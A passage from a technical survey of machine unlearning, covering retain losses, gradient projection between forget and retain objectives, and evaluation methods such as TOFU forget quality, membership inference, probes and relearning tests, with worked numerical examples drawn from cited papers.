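In *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) limit forgetting by editing captions. To make a model forget dogs, they have it caption a picture of a dog, and then they replace "dog" in the caption with another animal. For example, "a close-up of a dog's face" becomes "a close-up of a rabbit's face", while the description of the animal's light-coloured coat stays. They then train the model on the edited captions with cross-entropy.

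As is usual with invented answers, this first stage teaches the model to mislabel dogs as rabbits. A second stage corrects this with reinforcement learning. The model writes five captions for each picture. In the animal experiments, each use of "dog" or a synonym lowered a caption's score by 0.3, and a broader term such as "animal" raised it by 0.5. Training then favours captions that score above the average of the five.

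Suppose one caption says "dog", two say "rabbit" and two say "animal". Their rewards are −0.3, 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.14. Training makes "animal" more likely and "dog" and "rabbit" less likely. Without the reward for broader terms, "rabbit" would tie for the best score and training would favour it.

The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The model must forget dogs and elephants in the animal test, and three public figures, including the football manager Alex Ferguson, in the face test. "Denies identity" is the share of pictures of these three people for which the model does not answer yes when asked whether the picture shows that person.

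| Training | Omits forgotten animal | Names a wrong animal | Denies identity | Names a wrong person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped captions only | 71% | 29% | 92% | 87% |
| Rewards only | 98% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Both stages | 99% | 0.3% | 96% | 1.3% |
| Both, no reward for broader terms | 98% | 27% | 81% | 99.7% |

The wrong names here are for the forgotten pictures themselves, unlike the hallucination spillover that Ye and colleagues studied. For animals, the rewards alone did nearly as well as both stages together. The swapped captions mattered more for faces, where they raised the share of denials from 50% to 96%.

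There is no obvious broader term to replace a person's name, so for faces Jia and colleagues rewarded the model for using the word "sorry". When trained with the rewards alone, a newer model, Qwen3-VL-4B, named the wrong person and then apologised for the mistake. They fixed this by adding refusals to the first stage.

CUSE measures which words depend on the target, but this method requires someone to list the target's names, their synonyms and suitable broader terms by hand. CUSE also freezes the part of the model that processes images and trains the language part, whereas Jia and colleagues normally train only the image part. They argue that changing the language part teaches a model to avoid a name while it still recognises the face. In their ablation, training both parts sharply reduced forgetting on yes-or-no questions.

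That is a reason to doubt how deeply CUSE forgets, but Ding and colleagues did not use yes-or-no questions, and neither paper tests the other's method. Training only the image part also leaves a gap, because a model that no longer recognises Alex Ferguson's face could presumably still answer written questions about him using its unchanged language part.

Jia and colleagues also set two goals that can conflict. They want the model to behave as if it had been retrained without the forgotten pictures, and never to confidently name a wrong object. A captioning model retrained without dogs might call a dog a fox, just as Chen and colleagues' retrained classifier mistook rabbits for hamsters. Calling the dog "an animal" is more accurate but may be further from what retraining would produce.

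## Keeping behaviour on retained data close to the original

A model uses the same weights to caption dogs and cats, so training it to forget dogs can also damage its captions for cats. Most methods limit this damage with a retain loss, usually one of three. Cross-entropy trains the model to keep predicting the correct labels on retained data, KL divergence keeps its whole output distribution close to the original model's, and feature matching keeps its internal representations close to the original's.

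### What each retain loss misses

*TOFU* (2024), which introduced the fictitious authors, combines gradient ascent with either cross-entropy or KL on retained data. Suppose the original model mistakes a retained photograph of a dog for a wolf. The table compares the two losses, using invented numbers, for three predictions an unlearned model might make.

| Prediction | Dog | Wolf | Fox | Cross-entropy | KL to original |
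|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Mistake corrected | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| New mistake | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 1.20 |

For an example labelled "dog", cross-entropy depends only on the probability of "dog", so it stays the same if probability moves from "wolf" to "fox". KL divergence from the original model does change, but it penalises correcting a mistake almost as heavily as making a new one, so it preserves the original model's errors along with its skills.

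Both losses also depend on a clean retain set. If poisoned examples remain in it, cross-entropy trains the model on them again and KL preserves their effect. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) found that even retraining on the remaining data did not repair accuracy on the affected inputs unless the developer had identified nearly all the manipulated examples.

A subtler problem is that some of the original model's behaviour on retained data comes from the forget set, and retraining would change it. Take a model that predicts the average of its training values. Trained on 2, 4 and 9, it predicts 5 for everything. Without the 9 it would predict 3, but a retain loss that holds outputs at their original values keeps the prediction at 5. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, derive this shift for linear regression:

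retrained output − original output = K · e / n

Here e is the original model's error on the forgotten example, n is the number of training examples, and K measures how strongly the forgotten example influences the output in question. In the averaging model, e is 5 − 9 = −4, K is 1.5, and n is 3, so the prediction moves by −2.

Papers also disagree about the order of the two distributions in the KL term. Wu and Zhou put the original model's distribution first and call this the standard choice, while *CALIBURN* (2026) and *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) put the unlearned model's first. Suppose the original model gives two good answers probabilities of 0.50 and 0.49, with 0.01 left for everything else, and unlearning changes these to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The divergence is 1.57 with the original model first and 0.62 with the unlearned model first. Putting the original first therefore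 does more to stop the model from losing an alternative answer.

Feature matching is the retain term that RMU pairs with its random-vector forget loss. It measures distance between internal representations, which can be a poor guide to how much the output changes. Suppose a representation is (3, 4) and the next layer uses only the difference between the two numbers. Moving to (4, 5) gives a squared distance of 2 but does not change the output. Moving to (3.6, 3.4) gives a squared distance of only 0.72 but reverses the sign of the difference, which could change the answer.

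*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compared all three retain losses alongside NPO, using gradients to estimate how each training step affected performance on retained data. KL protected this performance more strongly than cross-entropy, and feature matching had an unstable effect. The paper recommends KL by default, but this comparison doesn't include the final accuracy with each loss.

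When Llama-2-7B was trained to forget 10% of the TOFU authors using gradient ascent with a KL term, its utility score fell from 0.63 to zero. A version of gradient ascent that pushes less on words that are already improbable kept utility at 0.62. At least in this test, using a forget loss that weakens as it succeeds helped retention more than adding the retain loss did.

A retain loss also protects only what its examples cover, and *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* points out that no retain set covers everything a language model knows. The retained examples most at risk are usually those closest to the forget set, so *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats them separately. Its method first raises the forget loss while preserving accuracy on less related examples, then restores accuracy on the related ones without undoing the forgetting.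 For models that learn to refuse, *SEPS* (2025) describes a retain loss that keeps the original answer likely on retained questions and makes a refusal less likely.

### When the retain data is missing

A developer may no longer have the training data. *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* (2025) addresses the case where only the trained model and the examples to forget are available. The paper notes that this makes it hard to check whether unlearning has preserved performance on the remaining data.

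A method can use the forgotten examples themselves to preserve other behaviour. Like RKLU, *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025) needs no retained data. It trains the model toward the same rescaled predictions that Seo and colleagues use, which keep the other classes' probabilities in their original proportions. Neither loss directly protects the model's response to a photograph of a car, because the training examples include no cars.

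Substitute data can help preserve behaviour beyond the subject it covers. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) used questions from a single subject as the only retain data. With its method, accuracy on social science questions fell by less than 0.05, compared with about 0.15 for most other methods. Every method had the same limited data, so the choice of method evidently matters too.

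### Why the two losses collide

Let g_f be the gradient of the forget loss and g_r the gradient of the retain loss. A forget step of size η changes the weights from θ to θ − η g_f. For a small step, the change in a loss is roughly its gradient multiplied by the change in the weights, so

L_retain(θ − η g_f) − L_retain(θ) ≈ −η (g_f · g_r)

The forget step also lowers the retain loss when the inner product g_f · g_r is positive, but it damages retained behaviour when the inner product is negative.

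A model with two weights might have a forget gradient of (1, −2) and a retain gradient of (1, 1). Decreasing the first weight lowers both losses, but increasing the second lowers the forget loss and raises the retain loss. The inner product of the gradients is 1 − 2 = −1, so a gradient descent step of size 0.1 on the forget loss raises the retain loss by about 0.1.

Projection removes the part of the forget gradient that causes the damage:

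g_f − ( g_f · g_r / ‖g_r‖² ) g_r = (1, −2) + ½ (1, 1) = (1.5, −1.5)

The new direction has an inner product of zero with (1, 1), so to first order it no longer disturbs retained data. *PURGE* (2026) applies this formula whenever the product is negative, and *GRU* (2025) constrains updates to language models for the same purpose. (Papers on gradient ascent often define g_f with the opposite sign, so *MAAT* (2026) projects when the product is positive.)

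The correction reduces forgetting somewhat. In the example, a small step along the new direction lowers the forget loss 90% as much as the original step would. This share is one minus the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients, so it would fall to about 10% at a cosine of −0.95. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that along strongly conflicting directions, any update that helps one objective must hurt the other. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) finds that the inner product determines the minimum loss in retained performance for a given amount of forgetting.

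*PURGE* says every projected step is guaranteed not to raise the retain loss, but this holds only to first order. If the retain loss has a curvature of 1 in every direction, the projected step of size 0.1 still raises it by about 0.02, compared with about 0.13 for the uncorrected step. These increases can add up over hundreds of steps.

Projection also needs a nonzero retain gradient. At the start of training, the unlearned model is identical to the original, so the KL and feature-matching losses are both zero and have no gradient. A method that relies on either alone cannot correct its first forget step. *PURGE* reduces this problem by adding cross-entropy to its retain loss.

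How severe the conflict is depends on what the model has to forget. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) measured little overlap between the forget and retain gradients for removing a whole class, but a lot for removing random examples and on the TOFU benchmark. Since a retrained model would still recognise most random examples, some of the conflict comes from trying to make the model forget more than it would if retrained.

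### What a fixed λ can do

Tuning λ sometimes avoids the conflict without projection. In the two-weight example, the combined gradient is (1, −2) + λ(1, 1). A gradient descent step lowers the retain loss when λ is above 0.5 and the forget loss when λ is below 5, so any value in between lowers both losses.

But the right range for λ changes during training. If the forget gradient shrinks to a tenth of its size, the range becomes 0.05 to 0.5, and a λ of 1, which worked before, makes the model relearn what it had forgotten.

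The gradient ascent objective also overshoots the retrained model, and no λ fixes this. In the averaging model, suppose training raises the squared error on 9 and lowers the squared errors on 2 and 4 with weight λ. The best prediction is 1 when λ is 2 and 2.68 when λ is 10. It approaches the retrained model's 3 only as λ grows without limit, which makes the forget loss negligible. When λ is 0.5 or below, the objective has no minimum. Zhao and colleagues derive this overshoot for linear regression in general. Unlearning runs usually stop long before reaching a minimum, so some gradient ascent can still bring the model closer to retraining, but how close depends on when the run stops.

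### Looking one retain step ahead

Patel and Qiu (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining*, try to guide training toward weights where the two gradients agree. They compute the forget loss after a trial step on the retained data:

L(θ) = L_retain(θ) + L_forget(θ − α g_r)

For a small α, the second term is approximately

L_forget(θ) − α (g_f · g_r)

Minimising the loss therefore also favours a larger inner product. In the two-weight example with α = 0.01, the conflict adds 0.01 to the loss. The trial step penalises forgetting if a little more training on retained data would undo it.

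Patel and Qiu contrast this with two earlier methods. SalUn adds the two losses with a fixed coefficient and changes only selected model weights, while Scissor Hands projects the gradients explicitly. For classifiers, Patel and Qiu forget by gradient ascent, which uses no reference, and their retain loss is cross-entropy.

They deleted random images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and whole identities from a set of celebrity faces. The table gives the difference from a retrained model in percentage points, averaged over four measures: accuracy on forgotten images, accuracy on retained images, accuracy on test images, and a membership score. "Plain sum" adds the same two losses without the trial step.

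| Deleted data | Plain sum | Trial step | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 3.15 | 0.89 | 1.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 3.51 | 2.62 | 2.18 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 4.28 | 3.96 | 4.11 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 15.64 | 8.07 | 8.54 |
| Faces, 10% of identities | 0.17 | 0.10 | 2.82 |
| Faces, 50% of identities | 18.70 | 0.95 | 2.01 |

The trial step improved on the plain sum every time. Patel and Qiu write that their method consistently has the smallest gap when half the data is removed, but SalUn had a smaller gap on CIFAR-10.

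A smaller gap did not always mean better retention. With half of CIFAR-100 deleted, the trial step lowered test accuracy from 70% to 63%, compared with 67% for the retrained model, and retained accuracy also fell slightly. The gap halved because the model forgot more. With the trial step, it misclassified 33% of the forgotten images, the same share as the retrained model; with the plain sum, it misclassified only 16%.

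The face results are much better evidence of protection. With half the identities deleted, test accuracy was 45% with the plain sum, 92% with the trial step and 88% with retraining. But Patel and Qiu do not give the λ they used for the plain sum or say that they tuned it, and a larger λ might have prevented the drop in accuracy. Their method also needs tuning, because its results depended on α, with 0.01 working best.

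On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the method took about half as long as Scissor Hands and slightly longer than SalUn. It preserved other images less well when used to make Stable Diffusion forget nudity. On ordinary prompts, a standard distance between generated and real images (lower is better) rose from 16.7 to 26.5, compared with 22.2 for Scissor Hands.

### Combining gradients with a reference

*Multi-Objective Reference-Aligned Machine Unlearning* changes both the forget loss and how the two gradients are combined. Its method, RAUL, pulls predictions on forgotten images toward either a uniform distribution or the model's average prediction on images it has never seen. This loss has a minimum, unlike the forget loss in gradient ascent.

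RAUL then projects each gradient so that it no longer conflicts with the other, and averages the results. In the two-weight example, the forget gradient becomes (1.5, −1.5), as before. The retain gradient (1, 1) becomes (1.2, 0.6), and the average is (1.35, −0.45). A step of size 0.1 along it lowers the forget loss by about 0.23 and the retain loss by 0.09. The same step along the average of the original gradients would lower them by 0.20 and 0.05.

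To first order, neither loss can increase. But if the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, both projected gradients are zero and training stops, no matter how much influence the data to be forgotten still has on the model.

The paper tests this rule against a fixed weighted sum on CIFAR-10, with random images deleted. The table shows the same kind of average gap that Patel and Qiu use.

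| Reference | 10%, fixed weight | 10%, projected | 50%, fixed weight | 50%, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3.24 | 2.53 | 10.70 | 6.75 |
| Unseen images | 2.72 | 2.23 | 9.52 | 9.22 |

Projection narrowed the gap in all four comparisons, but mostly by less than a point. The paper does not give the fixed weight or report tuning it, so this experiment, like Patel and Qiu's, does not show how a well-chosen λ would compare.

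The largest improvement, from 10.70 to 6.75, is the least convincing. Projection lowered retained accuracy in that case from 99% to 91% and test accuracy from 92% to 85%. The gap shrank partly because the retrained model scored only 80% on test images. Patel and Qiu's retrained model scored 92% with half of the same dataset deleted. Based on the average scores, the uniform reference's gap to their model would be about 4.5 points with a fixed weight and 5.4 with projection, so projection would look harmful. For the reference from unseen images, projection would still help, reducing the gap from about 3.9 to 3.0.

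RAUL's lead over earlier methods is also hard to interpret. The paper averages each method's results over several learning rates, including some that clearly failed. SalUn's gap at 10% deletion is 8.72 in this paper and 2.15 in Patel and Qiu's tests.

RAUL's unseen-image reference is the average of the model's predictions over all the unseen images. If these contain equal numbers of all ten classes, the average is close to 10% for each class, which is nearly the uniform distribution, even if the model is confident about every individual image. Neither reference therefore matches what retraining would produce for a typical forgotten photograph.

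### Requests to forget what the model never knew

These remedies assume that the forget set contains something the model has learned. A person who asks for deletion can list facts about themselves but can't tell which ones the model memorised. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the list doesn't match what the model memorised.

Kim and colleagues chose 20 of TOFU's fictitious authors and sorted 15 questions about each into three equal groups. They trained the model on the answers in two groups, and the deletion request covered only one of these. The answers in the third group were not in the training data. They then ran 60 steps of gradient ascent with no retain loss, first on the requested facts that were in the training data and then, in a separate run, on those plus the facts that were not. The table shows the average probability of the correct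 answers.

| Facts | Before | Request: known facts | Request: known and unseen facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known but not requested | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

Adding the unseen facts barely improved forgetting of the requested ones, but it did much more damage to answers about other authors. The model had nothing to forget about the unseen facts themselves. The damage looks smaller when measured by the wording of those answers, whose overlap with the correct answers was 0.64 in one run and 0.61 in the other.

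An incomplete request also failed to protect the people it concerned. When the request covered only known facts, the model lost omitted facts about the same authors at about the same rate as facts about everyone else. The model was getting worse in general and showed no sign of targeted forgetting beyond the requested facts.

The inner product helps explain the damage. The gradient on the forget set is the average of its examples' gradients, so unseen facts contribute to the change in retain loss in proportion to their share of the request. Kim and colleagues found that the gradients of unseen facts overlapped far more with the retain gradient than those of memorised facts did. Gradient ascent also pushes hardest on answers that are already improbable, including those about facts the model never learned.

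Their remedy is to ask the model what it knows about the person, split its answers into single facts, ask follow-up questions, and keep only the answers it gives consistently. Of the facts in the resulting forget set, 54% were still not among those the model had learned from TOFU. Two simpler ways of writing the set raised that share to 68% and 91%. In one test, retain loss rose more when the share was higher, by 0.11, 0.31 and 3.53 respectively. The main gradient-ascent results don't follow this order. Retained answers had a probability of 0.53 with the 91% set and 0.37 with the 68% set.

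A cross-entropy retain loss reduced the damage considerably, bringing the probability of retained answers to between 0.76 and 0.78 for all three sets. The less accurate sets still led to less forgetting, so retained data can limit the harm from a bad request without helping it remove what the model knows.

A forget loss with a good reference should avoid some of this harm. If a model has learned nothing about a person, its predictions should already resemble its average predictions for other names, so the loss starts near zero and has little gradient. Kim and colleagues tested gradient ascent, NPO and refusal training, but did not test a loss of this kind.

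## Testing whether the model has forgotten and what it has lost

A low forget loss shows only that training met its objective. To find out whether a model has forgotten, and what else it has lost, researchers have to test it on material outside the loss and, where they can, run the same tests on a retrained model. It makes sense to start with quick tests of the model's outputs, the only kind that WPU's five criteria cover. Researchers can then run slower tests, which examine representations or train the model further, only on the models that pass.

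### Accuracy and membership inference

The first test is accuracy on the forget and retain sets, which catches gross failures. On the forget set, the unlearned model should match the accuracy of a model retrained without that data, and this accuracy can be far above zero. In *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a model retrained without half the images of one CIFAR-10 class still classified 90.5% of the removed images correctly.

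To test membership inference, Hsu and colleagues train a simple classifier to tell training images from test images by the model's output probabilities, then apply it to the forgotten images. The table gives their results for ResNet-18, with the attack's failure rate converted into the share of forgotten images the classifier labels as training data. The last column gives the number of epochs of fine-tuning on the forget set before the loss on that set comes within 5% of the original model's.

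| Model | Accuracy, forgotten images | Accuracy, test images | Labelled as training data | Epochs to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 94.8% | 99.9% | n/a |
| Retrained | 90.5% | 93.3% | 77.5% | 17 |
| Further training on retained images | 100% | 94.3% | 99.9% | 0.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 38.6% | 86.0% | 100% | 1 |
| Gradient ascent plus retained images | 86.0% | 92.0% | 81.8% | 1 |
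| SCRUB | 87.6% | 92.7% | 92.9% | over 30 |
| RURK | 85.4% | 92.6% | 81.8% | over 30 |

When tested on a model that had never trained on the forgotten images, the attack still labelled 77.5% of them as training data. Classifiers are confident about most unseen images too, so this attack often mistakes them for training data. An unlearned model should therefore match the 77.5% rate. Even a good match is weak evidence of privacy, because a stronger attack might still detect that the model once trained on those images.

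For language models, *SOUL* (2024) measures the membership inference attack by AUC, the probability that it ranks a training example above an unseen one, and treats lower values as better. Lower is better only down to 0.5, which is chance. An attack with an AUC of 0.2 ranks the two wrongly about 80% of the time, so anyone could reverse its rankings to help identify the forgotten data.

Gradient ascent combined with training on retained images does well in the first three columns. Its average gap to the retrained model across four accuracy measures is 2.71 points, almost the same as the 2.65 for RURK, Hsu and colleagues' method. But it relearned the forgotten images in one epoch, while the retrained model needed 17, a difference that tests of accuracy and membership would not have detected.

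### TOFU's forget quality

A language model can express a fact in many ways, so TOFU compares probabilities instead of checking written answers. For each question about a forgotten author, it computes a truth ratio:

R = average over false answers of p(false answer)^(1/length) / p(paraphrased true answer)^(1/length)

The length is in tokens, and taking the root stops long answers from looking improbable merely because they are long. If the false answers have an average probability of 0.3 per token and the true answer has 0.6, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio near zero means the model gives the true answer a much higher probability per token than the false ones.

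*KUDA* (2026) counts a ratio near 1 as successful forgetting. But a retrained model can favour one answer for reasons unrelated to the deleted fact, such as a name that suggests a nationality. Forget quality avoids this problem by using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the unlearned model's ratios with the retrained model's.

Suppose the unlearned model's ratios on five questions are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, and the retrained model's are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1. Four-fifths of the unlearned model's ratios are at or below 0.5, and none of the retrained model's are, so the gap at 0.5 is 0.8. The test uses this gap because it is the largest at any value. If both sets came from the same distribution, a gap at least this large would occur about 8% of the time, so the p-value is 0.08.

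That is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the unlearned model would pass, although its ratios are plainly lower. Five questions are too few to detect the difference. The number of questions also matters in TOFU, where forgetting 1% of the authors involves 40 questions and forgetting 10% involves 400. If the largest gap is 0.1, the p-value is about 0.99 with 40 questions and 0.04 with 400. Scores from forget sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

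The test correctly gives high p-values when two models should agree. *TOFU* compared models trained on 90%, 95% and 99% of the data, using questions that none of them had trained on, and the p-values ranged from 0.77 to 0.99.

A more serious weakness is that the result depends on the wording of the true answer. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that forget quality changed considerably when computed with the original answers instead of paraphrases. Papers also define the score differently. Some report the p-value and others its base-10 logarithm, while *SOUL* reports one minus the p-value and tests for a difference between the forget and retain sets. *GUARD* (2025) takes the geometric mean of the false answers' probabilities.

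### What the model has lost

TOFU measures what the model has retained with a score called model utility, which *GUARD* describes as the harmonic mean of nine scores. These are answer probability, truth ratio and word overlap, each measured on retained authors, real authors and facts about the world. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) explains that the truth ratio is inverted here, so that higher is better. If eight scores are 0.8 and the ninth is 0.05, the harmonic mean is 0.30, compared with an ordinary average of 0.72. One very low score therefore pulls model utility down sharply, but you can't tell from model utility alone which score is low.

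TOFU also gives a poor baseline for measuring utility. Fan and colleagues found that teaching a model about TOFU's fictitious authors damages its ability to follow instructions, even before any unlearning. They therefore ran their main tests on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge that ordinary models already have.

Those tests show why multiple-choice questions are not enough. NPO and RMU lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on WMDP to 28% and 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When it had to write its own answers, the original model conveyed the correct fact in 70% of them, compared with 16% after RMU and 2% after NPO. NPO's lower score does not clearly make it the better method, because in one example the model repeated the same fragment over and over.

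NPO also did much worse than RMU at following instructions and solving school maths problems, which both require written answers. Fan and colleagues report MMLU accuracies of 46% for NPO and 60% for RMU, although they describe the two methods as comparable on multiple-choice tests of general ability.

General benchmarks can miss damage to knowledge closely related to the forgotten material. In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made vision-language models forget 250 real people, places and works, then asked about 500 related ones. After gradient ascent on text with lightweight fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the related facts fell from 82.3% to 71.4%. Its scores on most of the ten general benchmarks barely changed, although accuracy on science questions fell from 74.3% to 68.5%. Retain Cost captures damage to related facts only if its retain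 set includes them.

Truthfulness has to be tested separately. Fan and colleagues include TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Liu and colleagues use two tests of whether a model reports things that are not in a picture. Scores on both stayed within a point of the original model's, even after preference training on false passages. These tests would not show whether a model habitually invents biographies, which is the side effect that Hallucination Cost was meant to measure.

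Accuracy also doesn't show whether the model has lost a fact or is refusing to answer. A tester can ask the model harmless questions that the original answered correctly, and count refusals separately from wrong answers. Searching for "I don't know" will miss many refusals, because TOFU's stock refusals include "I'm drawing a blank on that one" and "That's something I need to look up". In Fan and colleagues' experiments, one refusal method harmed general ability much more than DPO did. They attribute this to how strictly the method pushes the model toward refusals, and a short phase of DPO beforehand reduced the damage. Counting refusals would test that explanation more directly.

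### Asking for the same fact in another way

In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) made Qwen2.5-VL-3B forget three celebrities and keep seven others. They asked the model to name the person in a photograph, reworded the question, and then asked whether the photograph showed a particular person.

With SimNPO, the model failed to name the forgotten people in 99.7% of their photographs, but it still said yes 85% of the time when asked directly about the right name. It also named the retained people in only 1% of their photographs. With Mmunlearner, which updates selected weights, the model never named a forgotten person and still named 87% of the retained ones, but it said yes to 41% of the direct questions.

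The reinforcement method by Jia and colleagues did best on the direct questions, with almost no loss on retained people. The two papers share several authors, so an independent test would be useful. The forgetting score counts any answer without the right name as forgetting, so gradient ascent scored 100% even though it named none of the retained people either.

A hint can also bring an answer back. When Lin and colleagues added descriptions that did not identify anyone, such as "a veteran football coach" for Alex Ferguson, RMU's forgetting score fell from 54% to 21%.

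Forgetting in text may not carry over to pictures. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B with NPO on written passages, and its accuracy on written questions about the targets fell from 85.1% to 49.8%. When a photograph replaced the target's name in the question, accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 71.0%. Training on passages paired with pictures transferred better, lowering accuracy to 45.2% on questions with pictures and 62.9% on those without. Across the methods they tried, the loss in transfer averaged 21 percentage points from text to pictures and 12 in the other direction.

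They also asked questions that need two facts, such as one about the place where a person was born. Accuracy on these fell by about a quarter after text-only NPO, compared with about two-fifths on the direct questions. The model could therefore still reason with some of the knowledge it retained, but without a retrained model for comparison, it's hard to say how much it should have lost.

### Looking at representations

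Other tests check for information that a model's outputs no longer reveal. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (June 2026), Yong, Ong and Chan used seven methods to remove aeroplanes from a CIFAR-10 classifier and compared the results with ten retrained models. Having ten is useful because retrained models' representations differ somewhat from one another.

Their main measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), starts with a table for each model of how similar it makes every pair of images. CKA is the cosine similarity between two such tables:

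CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / ( ‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖ )

where each row of X or Y holds one image's representation. Between retrained models it ranged from 0.78 to 0.84 on the aeroplanes.

They also trained a linear probe on all ten classes. Separately, they fine-tuned each model on five aeroplanes until it recognised 90% of the aeroplanes in the test set. Every unlearned model in the next table correctly classified almost no aeroplanes but at least 96.9% of the retained images.

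| Model | Membership score | CKA with retrained models | Probe accuracy, aeroplanes | Epochs to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.1% | 0.58 | 98.2% | n/a |
| Retrained | 26.3% | 0.80 | 45.1% | 44–48 |
| SCRUB | 40.2% | 0.52 | 46.0% | 4–5 |
| Amnesiac | 4.2% | 0.09 | 74.7% | never |
| SSD | 4.9% | 0.60 | 70.2% | 25–35 |
| POUR-D | 11.0% | 0.63 | 70.2% | 15–16 |

The probe correctly identified about 70% or more of the aeroplanes from three models, although they could no longer be identified from the models' outputs. The baseline is the probe's score for the retrained model, which was 45% here and 65% in a similar test by Seo and colleagues.

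Amnesiac and SSD overshoot because their membership scores fall far below the retrained model's 26.3%, although Yong and colleagues treat lower scores as better. All seven methods had CKA scores outside the range of the retrained models. A low CKA score shows that the representations differ from those after retraining, which can mean that the model kept some knowledge or that unlearning damaged it.

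The measures also disagree with one another. SCRUB nearly matched retraining on the probe but recovered the forgotten class in four or five epochs. By then its accuracy on every other class had fallen to zero, so it had probably learned to classify every image as an aeroplane. Amnesiac left more information for the probe than SSD did, but never recovered the class within the time allowed. Three of the ten retrained models didn't recover it either, and POUR-D recovered it in two runs out of three. The probe and CKA are therefore poor substitutes for testing relearning directly.

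### Slightly altered forget examples

Hsu and colleagues, in their January 2026 paper, tested the images immediately around each forgotten one. They made 100 copies of it with a little random noise and calculated

residual knowledge = share of copies the unlearned model gets right / share the retrained model gets right

If the unlearned model classifies 60 of the copies correctly and the retrained model 40, the ratio is 1.5. On CIFAR-10, with noise of size about 0.03, more than 7% of the forgotten images showed residual knowledge. The ratio was also above 1 for the original model and the one trained further on retained images. It was below 1 for gradient ascent and SSD, even without noise.

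Hsu and colleagues consider a ratio below 1 tolerable for privacy, but it still indicates over-forgetting if the goal is to match retraining. RURK lowers the ratio by raising the loss on altered copies of the forgotten images. Like the SCRUB model, the RURK model needed more than 30 epochs to relearn the forgotten images, compared with 17 for the retrained model, which suggests that RURK had over-forgotten them.

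They also prove that some disagreement near forgotten images is unavoidable in high dimensions, even for methods with a formal guarantee. The proof assumes that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs. Two independently retrained models would also disagree on some noisy copies, so a ratio slightly above 1 means little without a range like the one Yong and colleagues computed.

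### A perfect reference that did not prevent relearning

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested output matching with the best possible reference. They trained one language model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. If the aim is to forget Korean, the English-only model is the retrained model, which they call the oracle.

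They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's predictions on both languages, until the KL divergence was close to zero. By any test of outputs on this material, unlearning had succeeded. They then fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates, and recorded the best performance across rates at each step. The bilingual model regained Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A second experiment, in which the model had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, gave the same result.

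Lee and colleagues also trained a network with random weights to match the same predictions, using the same loss. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, so the bilingual model's faster relearning must come from what its weights contained before matching began.

A toy model shows how an unlearned model and a retrained model can give the same output but differ internally. Let the output on a forgotten input be a · b, where a is the strength of an internal feature and b connects that feature to the output. The original model has a = 5, and unlearning sets b to zero without changing a. A retrained model never developed the feature, so it has a = 0.1 and b = 0, and both the unlearned and retrained models output zero.

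If we now train each model toward an output of 1 with the loss ½(1 − ab)² and a step size of 0.01, the first gradient step changes b by 0.01 · a, which is 0.05 for the unlearned model and 0.001 for the retrained one. Their outputs become 0.25 and 0.0001. The unlearned model covers a quarter of the distance in one step because it still contains the feature and only has to reconnect it. Yong and colleagues prove that representations can also differ while every prediction stays the same.

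This is the strongest challenge to the methods in the earlier sections, since it would apply even if their references were perfect. Georgiev and colleagues' oracle matching came close to retraining, but they judged this by comparing outputs. It is less clear how far the result extends to small deletions, because Korean made up half the training data and a few photographs leave much less behind in the model. However, the image classifier relearned in one epoch instead of 17, which suggests that the problem doesn't require such a large forget set.

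How much this matters in practice depends on who can change the weights. Someone who can only send questions to a model can't fine-tune it, but anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public.

### Distilling into a fresh or partly reset student

In the toy model, a student that starts with random weights and sees only the teacher's outputs never receives the strong feature a. Lee and colleagues tested this with realistic teachers, after applying gradient ascent plus a retain loss, a uniform target, or RMU to make them unlearn. Students that started from random weights were more resistant to relearning than their teachers, and some were nearly as resistant as a model trained on filtered data.

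A student also inherits its teacher's faults. On arithmetic, the RMU teacher scored 62% on the skills it should keep and 6.8% on those it should lose, while the teacher with the uniform target scored 80% and 1.3%. The RMU teacher's student relearned the removed skills faster than the other students did.

Starting again from random weights takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried a partial reset, called UNDO:

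new weight = (1 − α) · unlearned weight + α · β · noise

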